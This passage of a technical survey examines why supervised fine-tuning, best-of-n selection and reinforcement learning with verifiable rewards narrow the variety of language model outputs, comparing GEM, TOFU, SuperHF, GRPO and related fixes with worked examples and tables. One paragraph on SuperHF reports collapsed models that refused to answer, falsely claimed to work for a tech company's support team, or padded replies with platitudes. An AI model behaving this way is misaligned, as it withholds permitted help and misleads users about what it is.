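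The bound is weak for long texts because KL adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows any collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues say that it isn't informative for their programming experiment. It also gives little information about rare answers, because they hardly affect collision probability.

### Surveys and programs

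To test the theory on artificial languages with known probabilities, they trained 10,000 small models on each of two languages, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one setting, they first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, then fine-tuned them for 4,000 steps regardless of dataset size. With 500 examples, the average ratio was about 4.5, and the variance term accounted for all of the excess because the runs had become overconfident about different things.

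They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human answers to three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, region and education, and a list of answers to choose from. Separately, they trained the same models on CodeNet, a collection of human submissions to programming contests, and compared the programs' structure. The table gives median collision ratios before training and after training on the largest dataset, with the range across the three surveys.

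| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Programs, before | Programs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Ordinary SFT made the narrow models more varied and, on programs, made the two over-varied models less varied. On the surveys, it also moved the models' answers closer to the human ones. The median total variation from the human distribution was between 0.32 and 0.76 before training, depending on the model and survey, and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards. A model can match the human collision probability without matching the human distribution, for example by swapping the popularity of two options.

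Fine-tuning on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level of variety. Qwen3.5 2B started almost at the human level on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 at one of the smaller dataset sizes. With early stopping, about 3,000 answers were enough to bring every model within 10% of the human level on every survey. That is only about eight answers per question on the General Social Survey, so the models must have learned how much people disagree partly from other questions.

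The survey result is strong evidence that the SFT loss doesn't inherently narrow a model, but the conditions were favourable. The responses were single letters from many people, and Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on the training questions, with some respondents held out. A chatbot, however, has to write long answers to prompts that aren't in any dataset.

The programming result is harder to interpret. For one Qwen model, only 13.5% of outputs were valid Python before training, compared with 89.7% afterwards, and the ratios cover only valid programs. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid, so wrong solutions may have contributed to the models' variety. Default sampling settings also differed between models.

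### Narrow data, rare patterns and forgetting

The simplest reason SFT would narrow a model is that its training data are narrow. Developers often take responses from a few existing models. The Alpaca dataset comes from a GPT-3.5 model, and UltraFeedback contains responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 chat models, among others. A model that imitates such text faithfully should end up less varied than one that imitates the web. This may have happened to text-davinci-002, which was trained on top-rated model outputs.

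*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes two further causes. The first is that in a short training run, the model learns the dominant patterns in the data and neglects the rare ones. If an expression appears in only 2% of the relevant places, training may end before the model has learned to use it that often. The second is forgetting. In pretraining, the model learned many plausible continuations that a small fine-tuning dataset doesn't contain, and each update lowers their probability slightly, with no examples to raise it again.

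They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca and tested them on story openings and short instructions. For the three models that had only been pretrained before this, self-BLEU, which measures overlap between responses, roughly doubled or more on the stories and more than tripled on the instructions. Their average quality scores from a language model judge also rose on both tests, in one case from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

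The only exception among the twelve comparisons was Qwen3 8B on stories, where self-BLEU fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. This model had already been fine-tuned and kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story. Klypa and Cherednichenko take this as a reason to study SFT on models with no earlier fine-tuning.

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that the loss of diversity is inherent in the standard SFT pipeline, which seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Klypa and Cherednichenko compare the tuned model with the base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the people who wrote the data. A model can become less diverse than its base model while moving closer to its training data. Distinguishing faithful imitation from neglect of rare patterns requires knowing how varied the Alpaca responses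 to a single prompt would have been, but the dataset has only one response per prompt.

### Overconfidence from repeated passes

Mathematics problems with a single right answer allow a clearer test, because varied solutions give a model a measurable advantage when it has several attempts. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on 30,000 rephrased school and competition problems, going through the data ten times. They drew 100 solutions to each test problem at several points during training. Pass@1, the chance that a single solution is correct, kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32, the chances that at least one of 4 or 32 solutions is correct, peaked much earlier and then fell.

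Gemma's solutions to school math problems grew more alike during training. The shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations fell, and the solutions varied less in meaning. Late in training, the model tended to use the same reasoning and reach the same answer each time it attempted a problem, whether or not that answer was right.

Suppose that early in training a model solves every problem with probability 0.5, and later it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 50% to 60%, but pass@4 has fallen from 94% to 60%. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound. If ρ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

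average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

The upper bound rises with accuracy and falls with the variance across problems. In the example, it is exact for the early model but gives 84% for the later one, where the true value is 60%, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

Dang and colleagues' explanation is overconfidence. Once a model ranks the right token first everywhere in its training data, it can still reduce the loss by raising that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. In a simple linear classifier whose training data are perfectly separable, gradient descent increases the weights without limit and drives every probability towards 0 or 1. These large weights also make the classifier confident about new examples that it misclassifies. Dang and colleagues show this for the classifier and suggest that something similar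 happens in language models, which is plausible but not proven.

The model has not reached the broad target, since its average loss on new text would be lower if it were less confident. This overconfidence comes from how training proceeds and from the limited data, and it would disappear with unlimited fresh examples.

A simple fix by Dang and colleagues supports this reading. They averaged the weights of the latest model and the model after the first pass. The averaged model had better pass@1 than the latest model and better pass@k than the early one. Raising the temperature also increased pass@k, but it lowered accuracy and never reached the averaged model's pass@k. So the latest model didn't have to lose variety to reach its accuracy.

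Many of the lost answers also remained possible, but with low probability. If one could list Gemma's most probable distinct answers instead of sampling at random, the best pass@4 on school mathematics would rise from 67% to 83%.

The effect was milder for a larger model with broader data. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost some diversity after five passes over 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but its pass@k still improved, though more slowly. Dang and colleagues add in a workshop version, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), that pass@k didn't recover when they continued with reinforcement learning or self-improvement. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the whole phenomenon, reporting that gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@k. But its comparison covers models trained with reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence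 about repeated passes of SFT.

### Changing the SFT loss

Li and colleagues designed GEM to reduce how much probability SFT takes from unobserved tokens. It replaces π in the update with a sharper distribution q, proportional to π raised to the power 1/β. (This β is a GEM setting, unrelated to the KL penalty in RLHF.) In the four-token example with β = 0.7, the logits change by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The logits of the most likely unobserved tokens now fall more, and the rarest token's logit falls by 0.06 instead of 0.10.

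The average update is zero when q equals the data distribution p, which means that π is proportional to p raised to the power β. With β = 0.7, an 80/20 split in the data becomes about 73/27 in the model. GEM therefore aims at a target broader than its data. Li and colleagues prove that the same target minimises

KL(π‖p) − γ · entropy(π), where γ = 1/β − 1

This objective is a reverse KL with extra weight on entropy. Omura and colleagues made the opposite adjustment to DPO to make it narrower. The objective thus gives more varied outputs than standard SFT, even though it uses the "mode-seeking" divergence and standard SFT uses the "mass-covering" forward KL.

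After three passes of fine-tuning on UltraFeedback with the ordinary loss, Llama 3.1 8B's output distribution had an entropy of 0.42. Two common remedies for overfitting, shrinking the weights and adding noise to the inputs, left the entropy at 0.41 and 0.43, while GEM raised it to 0.76.

| | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programs correct, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
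| Programs correct, 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average loss on six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on a temperature-scaled distribution, so with unlimited training a GEM model would match an ordinary one sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They add that real runs stop well short of that point and end up with different weights. The unchanged accuracy on single attempts also suggests that GEM does more than raise the temperature, which would normally reduce accuracy somewhat.

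Their own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. In a typical setting, focal loss gives a token with probability 0.2 about forty times the weight of a token with probability 0.9. The table shows self-BLEU, which is lower when outputs are more varied.

| Model and test | Base | Ordinary SFT | Focal loss | GEM | TOFU |
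|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, stories | 12.3 | 24.5 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instructions | 13.9 | 45.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B, stories | 9.3 | 23.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Pythia 12B, instructions | 8.4 | 35.9 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 16.1 |

Training on the same data with the new loss functions reversed most of the decline in variety on stories and more than half of it on instructions, usually with a small drop in quality. Klypa and Cherednichenko see this as support for the two causes they proposed, since GEM was meant to prevent forgetting and focal loss to help with rare patterns. The support is fairly weak, because any loss function that makes a model less confident would increase variety, whatever had reduced it.

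Results on mathematics were mixed. On all three benchmarks, three models trained with TOFU solved more problems at least once in repeated attempts than the same models did after ordinary SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the average success rate as stagnant or slightly lower, but in one case it fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. With GEM, all three models had a higher average success rate on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K than after ordinary SFT, but they solved fewer problems at least once.

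### What selection does to the target

Developers often fine-tune a model on responses selected from its own samples. The loss is still a forward KL, but selection changes the distribution that the model is trained to match.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie and a share u of the reference model's responses score below some level, the selected response scores below that level with probability uⁿ, because all n samples must. The top-scoring 10% of the reference model's responses therefore have a probability of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after selection.

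| n | Best tenth | Worse half | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 6% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 81% | 0.0015% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 99.9% | practically 0 | 3.17 nats |

The last column is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true KL is at most this value for every prompt. For n = 16 the bound is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, which is small given how much the probabilities shift.

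Best-of-16 sampling comes close to the RLHF target with a moderate KL penalty. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, taking the best of 16 samples raises the average reward by about 1.77s. The largest possible gain at the same KL, 1.84 nats, is about 1.92s, by the formula given earlier for the RLHF optimum. If RLHF counts as mode-seeking because its target favours high-scoring responses, then so does imitating the best of 16 samples.

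The two targets do differ in detail. Selection can make a response at most n times as probable as it was under the reference model, because the winner must be among n samples, while a KL-penalised target has no such limit. For example, if the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding, the best of 16 ends at most 1.6% of stories that way, however highly the reward model scores weddings.

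Selection uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where B scored 0.1 more than A, the RLHF target at β = 0.1 raised B's probability from 30% to 58%. Best-of-16 raises it to 99.7%, and would do so even if B scored only a millionth more than A.

Fine-tuning on the selected samples then minimises the forward KL to their distribution. The more faithfully the model covers this distribution, the less often it produces responses from the lower-scoring half. It may also lose variety of meaning, depending on what the top-scoring tenth contains. Most kinds of response remain if good responses of many kinds score that highly, but if the reward model scores one style above the others, the whole tenth may be in that style.

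### Repeating the selection

Several methods repeat selection and fine-tuning over multiple rounds. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples responses from the current model, fine-tunes it on those the reward model ranks highest, and then samples again from the fine-tuned model.

Mild selection becomes severe when a developer repeats it. Suppose each round trains the model on the best of four samples, and the model imitates them perfectly. After the first round, the chance that a response ranks below the original model's u-quantile is u⁴. The second round draws four samples from this new model, so the chance becomes (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶. After the third it is u⁶⁴, the same as for best-of-64 from the original model. Over these three rounds, the share of responses that fall in the original model's best tenth rises from 10% to 34%, 81% and 99.9%. Ten rounds would equal the best of about a million samples.

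If a single response has the highest reward, further rounds of selection and training move the model towards producing only that response, which is also where reinforcement learning on reward alone leads. Each round minimises a forward KL divergence and could fit its target perfectly, so the concentration comes entirely from the target changing from round to round.

Selecting samples by correctness has a different effect. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" method of 2022, has a model write out its reasoning for each problem and fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails a problem, it gets the answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Leaving the hints aside, all correct attempts count equally, so the target is the model's own distribution with the wrong attempts removed. The correct solutions keep their relative probabilities, as equally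 rewarded outputs do at the RLHF optimum. If the model matched this target perfectly, a second round would change nothing, because there would be no wrong attempts left to remove.

In practice, the loop runs on a limited number of samples, so chance removes variety even when nothing favours one method over another. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often for a problem, a developer keeps four correct attempts each round, and the model learns their proportions exactly. The chance that two new solutions use different methods starts at 50% and shrinks on average by a quarter each round, falling below 3% after ten rounds. This loss is the variance term in Skobelev and colleagues' formula, accumulated over rounds. Real models should lose variety more slowly because they learn from many similar problems at once, which averages out some of the chance.

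### Selection with and without a KL penalty

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tested whether a penalty could prevent such a loop from collapsing. Their method samples a batch of responses to a prompt, typically 16, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It then takes one training step on

KL(selected ‖ π) + β · KL(starting model ‖ π)

and repeats. Both terms are forward KLs. With β = 0, this is ordinary SFT on selected samples in a loop.

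They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model, with both versions and measured word overlap between pairs of responses from the same test dataset. The paired responses were generally to different prompts, so this measures diversity across inputs. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its responses became very similar to one another. With β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the responses stayed about as similar to one another as the base model's.

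Some of the collapsed models apologised and refused to answer, some claimed to belong to the support team of a large technology company, and some added irrelevant platitudes to every response. These habits resemble the stock endings that Janus collected. They came from training with a supervised loss on the model's own best samples, without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The form of the penalty helps explain why it worked so well. A weighted sum of two forward KLs is lowest when π is a weighted average of the two distributions:

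π = (selected + β · starting model) / (1 + β)

SuperHF applies the loss token by token, so the average holds for each next token. At β = 0.35, the starting model's probabilities make up 26% of the mixture, however narrow the selected samples are. This share depends only on β and would fall to about 1% at β = 0.01. With the reverse KL penalty of RLHF, a large enough reward can make any response's probability negligible.

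A weaker penalty was enough if the model had already had some SFT on instructions. Across five random seeds, this earlier training widened the range of β that gave both high reward and varied responses. Calibration on a multiple-choice test was also better after SuperHF than after RLHF. The instruction-tuned model's mean squared calibration error was 0.0081, and it fell to 0.0050 after SuperHF and rose to 0.0102 after RLHF with PPO. Mukobi and colleagues guess that the supervised loss explains the difference, but SuperHF and their RLHF runs also used different KL penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

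## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, every right answer earns the same reward. The labeller preferences that RLHF amplifies, and that narrow its target distribution, therefore play no part. Models trained this way still often lose variety, so RLVR is a good place to look for narrowing caused by the training process itself.

### How GRPO updates a model

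The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the advantage. It limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

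If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

GRPO as first published also subtracts a KL penalty, but many recipes now leave it out. Practitioners usually do so because they consider the penalty needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). Without the penalty, the objective is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of how varied they are.

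### Two correct methods

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.30 and by method B with probability 0.02, and fails the rest of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, under a KL penalty, the optimal policy preserves the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so it still uses A 15 times as often as B for any penalty weight β. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. That model would use A about 94% of the time and B about 6%.

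Training uses sampled answers, and when B has probability 0.02, a group of eight contains no B about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). In such a group, B's probability changes only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Early in training this can raise B's probability a little, since the wrong answers are losing probability. Later it lowers B's probability. Suppose the model has reached 0.90 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.08 for wrong answers, and a group contains seven As and one wrong answer. One GRPO step of size 1 on the logits raises A to about 0.94 and lowers B to about 0.015, a loss of a quarter of B's probability, even though B was neither sampled nor marked wrong.

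Groups that do contain B push the other way, but they don't restore the balance on average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves this for a simple model in which each outcome has its own logit and training follows the exact average gradient of the reward, with no sampling noise:

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. A and B have the same a, but A's is multiplied by 0.30 and B's by 0.02, so A's logit rises fifteen times as fast. Following this rule through the example, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome, gives these results:

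| Answers right | A to B in training | B's share in training | B's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 15 to 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 21 to 1 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 90 to 1 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 200 to 1 | 0.5% | 6.2% |

The last column shows the target of the KL-penalised objective at the β that gives the same accuracy. Training reaches that accuracy but far overshoots the target's ratio. The drift slows as errors disappear, because a shrinks towards zero, but nothing reverses it. Sampling also adds randomness. Once B is down to 0.5%, about 96% of groups contain no sample of it.

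The proof that collapse is inevitable covers only an objective made of reward alone, so the paper's claim that it happens whatever the exploration or regularisation is too strong. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 15 to 1, and whether that prevents collapse depends on β and the length of the run. A language model also shares its weights across problems, so training on other problems could preserve B or eliminate it.

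Negative updates can push in the same direction. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that RLVR has the same squeezing effect as DPO, where training against improbable outputs makes the most probable output even more probable. When a model nearly always solves a problem, its wrong answers are improbable, and GRPO gives them the largest negative advantages. Pushing them down gives A more of the freed probability than it would get at the KL-penalised optimum.

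### Base models that overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k with k up to 1,024. In the mathematics tests, most of the trained models started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their training rewarded only correct answers. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples.

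The trained models did better on a single attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave similar results.

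They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, because lucky guesses can raise pass@k. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23, so lucky guesses explain little of the result there. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models, and concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones.

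The optimum of the KL-penalised objective can't explain a falling pass@k. A model at that optimum is at least as likely as the base model to answer each problem correctly, so its pass@k can't be lower for any k. Either the trained models didn't reach the optimum, or what they learned on the training problems didn't carry over to the test problems.

Later results are more mixed. Huo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and measured pass@128 on five mathematics contests. Averaged over the contests, the 1.5B model fell from 40% to 36–37%, depending on the amount of training data, while the 7B model rose from 35% to 47–51%. They suggest that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution. But the 7B model unexpectedly scored below the 1.5B model before training, perhaps because it often failed to format its answers as expected, so some of its gain may reflect better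 formatting. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that pass@1 and pass@k generally rose together, which is further evidence that training doesn't always lower pass@k.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method designed to raise both scores. It finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@256 both improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This contradicts Yue and colleagues less than the title suggests, because the teacher supplies new solutions, and they had already found that imitating a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model solves.

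### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what this means. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems from the same source stayed at about 72%. The share of eight-answer groups with at least seven correct answers grew from 16% to 64%.

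On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The gain is small relative to the loss, which is a strong argument for stopping sooner. But the base model's pass@256 averaged 79.7%, so about half of the total loss had already happened by the fifth pass, along with nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

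They have a second explanation for the earlier loss. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's outputs on its most common solution. By this standard, most updates overtrain the model from the first pass onwards.

They tested the idea by training only on problems with a given number of right answers in the group of eight. Training only on problems where all eight answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more right answers tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of right answers. They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems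 were no longer solved. Chance explains part of this change, since a problem that a model solves on average once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

When all eight answers fail, training consists entirely of negative updates, so the success of those runs seems to contradict Huo and colleagues' result. The two may be compatible, because squeezing comes from penalising improbable outputs, and the wrong answers to a problem the model can't solve are the ones it usually gives. Penalising those should spread probability out, though neither paper tests this directly.

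The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 for a training variant that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. The last row adds Bayesian boundary gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k and skips problems already solved often enough.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 / pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
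| 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| 10 passes | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| With BBG | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG kept the base model's pass@256 but gave up one or two points of pass@1. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the same schedule overtrains a larger model on broader data.

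### A target the model can't reach

Dymetman gives a different reason for collapse, which would apply even with perfect optimisation. The filtered model is the best possible target, but a real model may be unable to match it exactly. Some property of the target must then be sacrificed, and when β is small, losing variety lowers the training objective very little.

In the two-method example, dropping method B barely increases the KL penalty. The filtered model has a KL divergence from the base model of −ln 0.32, or 1.14 nats, while a model that always uses method A has −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalties differ by about 0.0006, so dropping B improves the training objective if it raises accuracy by even a tenth of a percentage point. Repeating one solution is also easier to learn than reproducing the right mixture of solutions at every point where they branch.

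His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model receives only the previous token as input, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. It put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at β = 0.2, and 97% on one of those three at β = 0.1.

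In this toy example, coverage and accuracy conflict. Dymetman correctly stresses that the same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the version that minimises the forward KL was correct only about 39% of the time, against 35% for the base model, and a developer who wants right answers would hardly accept that.

Language models can look back at the whole text, so the handicap of seeing only one token doesn't apply to them, and he presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. In a further run that may be more relevant, he let the model see both earlier tokens, so that it could match the target exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, but starting from a model already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably. The target was the same in both cases, so the path taken in training must have mattered. Early in training,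 the model overshoots the right mixture as it quickly becomes more accurate, and the weak penalty brings it back slowly, if at all.

### Two attempts to repair the objective

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL. They argue that GRPO implicitly minimises a reverse KL and so reinforces the first good solution it finds. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), adds a term to the GRPO loss that acts within each group of answers:

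target share of answer i = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α)

model's share of answer i = exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ)

extra loss = average of (target share − model's share)²

Here φ is the answer's average log probability per token, and α sets how strongly the target favours higher rewards. Answers with equal rewards get equal target shares.

DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, which have many acceptable solutions but few good ones. The Quality Ratio compares a model's solutions with near-optimal ones from conventional software. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems given as text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems given as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. It also gained 2.0% on mathematics.

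These gains in quality are useful, but they are indirect evidence about variety and weaker evidence about forward KL. The paper uses a squared error as the added loss because the gradient of a forward KL can grow without limit. This loss covers only the answers in the group, so it does not help a method that none of them uses. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also hides large differences. If two answers of 100 tokens have averages of −1.0 and −1.1, their shares in the formula differ by about 10%, but the first answer is about 22,000 times as probable as the second.

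*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes IPS-GRPO, which divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. The division is meant to cancel the multiplication by probability in the A-to-B formula. If a group of eight contains four As and one B, each with a reward of 1, each A's reward becomes 2 and the B's becomes 8, so A and B receive equal totals.

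One test used a grid with two goals of equal reward. Thirty-five paths led to the first goal and seven to the second. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early on, but ended up going to the first nearly every time. A policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept reaching both, although it still settled on a few of the paths to each.

A larger test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must generate all the hypotheses that fit some data. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that appeared in each trained model's samples. FlowRL, like DMPO, has a target that gives equally good answers equal probability, but it approaches that target by minimising a reverse KL.

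| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The improvement is large and consistent across five random seeds. On causal graphs, the best of fifteen combinations of settings gave 43.9%, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. The method also needs a way to tell outcomes apart. On an ordinary mathematics problem, where the outcome is the final number, methods A and B would count as the same outcome, and the correction would not protect B.

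### Where the diagnoses conflict

IPS-GRPO changes the rewards and leaves the divergence alone, so its success suggests that reverse KL is not the whole cause. FlowRL is evidence against blaming average reward, because its optimum treats equally good answers equally, yet it narrowed about as much as GRPO. That narrowing fits the diagnosis of Li and colleagues, who mention FlowRL as a method that remains prone to mode-seeking, but it could also mean that training stopped in a narrow phase. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost pass@256 by stopping early and skipping solved problems, while keeping the same divergence and still rewarding correct answers.

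DMPO and IPS-GRPO also target a broader distribution than the ordinary optimum. In the two-method example, they would push A and B towards equal shares instead of 15 to 1. Any steady push towards equality will offset a drift towards the favourite, whatever causes the drift, so their success can't show which diagnosis is right. A sharper test would use a training method that targets exactly 15 to 1 and check whether training stays at that ratio.

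The explanations are partly compatible. Popular solutions gain probability faster because the model samples them more often. Long training gives this process more time, and a weak or missing KL penalty does little or nothing to counter it. The role of reverse KL in the strict sense is the least certain. Without a KL penalty, there is no broad target distribution whose modes the model could drop, only a set of equally good optima, and the course of training determines which one the model approaches.

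### Forgetting less while narrowing more

Other research seems to point the other way. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved far more of a model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. Among the solutions to a task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. Lambert attributes the difference to on-policy sampling, because a model that learns from its own answers can only reinforce things it already does.

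The two-method example shows that closeness to the starting model and variety are different quantities. Suppose there is a third correct method, C, which the base model uses once in a thousand attempts.

| Model after training | KL from the base model | Methods in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.14 nats | A, and B occasionally |
| Always A | 1.20 nats | A |
| Half A, half C | 3.36 nats | A and C |
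| Always C | 6.91 nats | C |

A model that loses B altogether during reinforcement learning ends up only 0.06 nats further from the starting model than the ideal does. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that use A and C equally produces a more varied model, but one that is almost three times as far from the starting model. If forgetting increases with this KL divergence, the supervised model will also forget more.

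Dymetman proves that, of all fully correct models, the filtered model is closest to the base model, so a strict preference for the nearest such model would keep B at its original share. The bias that Shenfeld and colleagues describe is apparently too coarse to preserve that share, which is unsurprising when the difference is 0.06 nats. The two findings would conflict only if a model collapsed onto one exact wording of each solution, because that can move it hundreds of nats from the base model on a long answer. A model that uses one method but varies the wording can narrow while staying close to the base model.

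## Experiments that compare the methods on the same models

Researchers can measure how much each fine-tuning method narrows a model by training copies of one model with different methods, or following one model through its training stages, and comparing the variety of the responses. Researchers have done this in three studies with nearly the same tools, drawing 16 responses per prompt and scoring them for word variety (EAD), embedding distance and contradiction (NLI). The results differ on where most of the variety is lost, partly because preference training started from very different SFT models.

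### PPO against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model from 2023. Later work still builds on the study's design. For SFT, they fine-tuned LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran PPO from the SFT model with β = 0.05. To measure per-input diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

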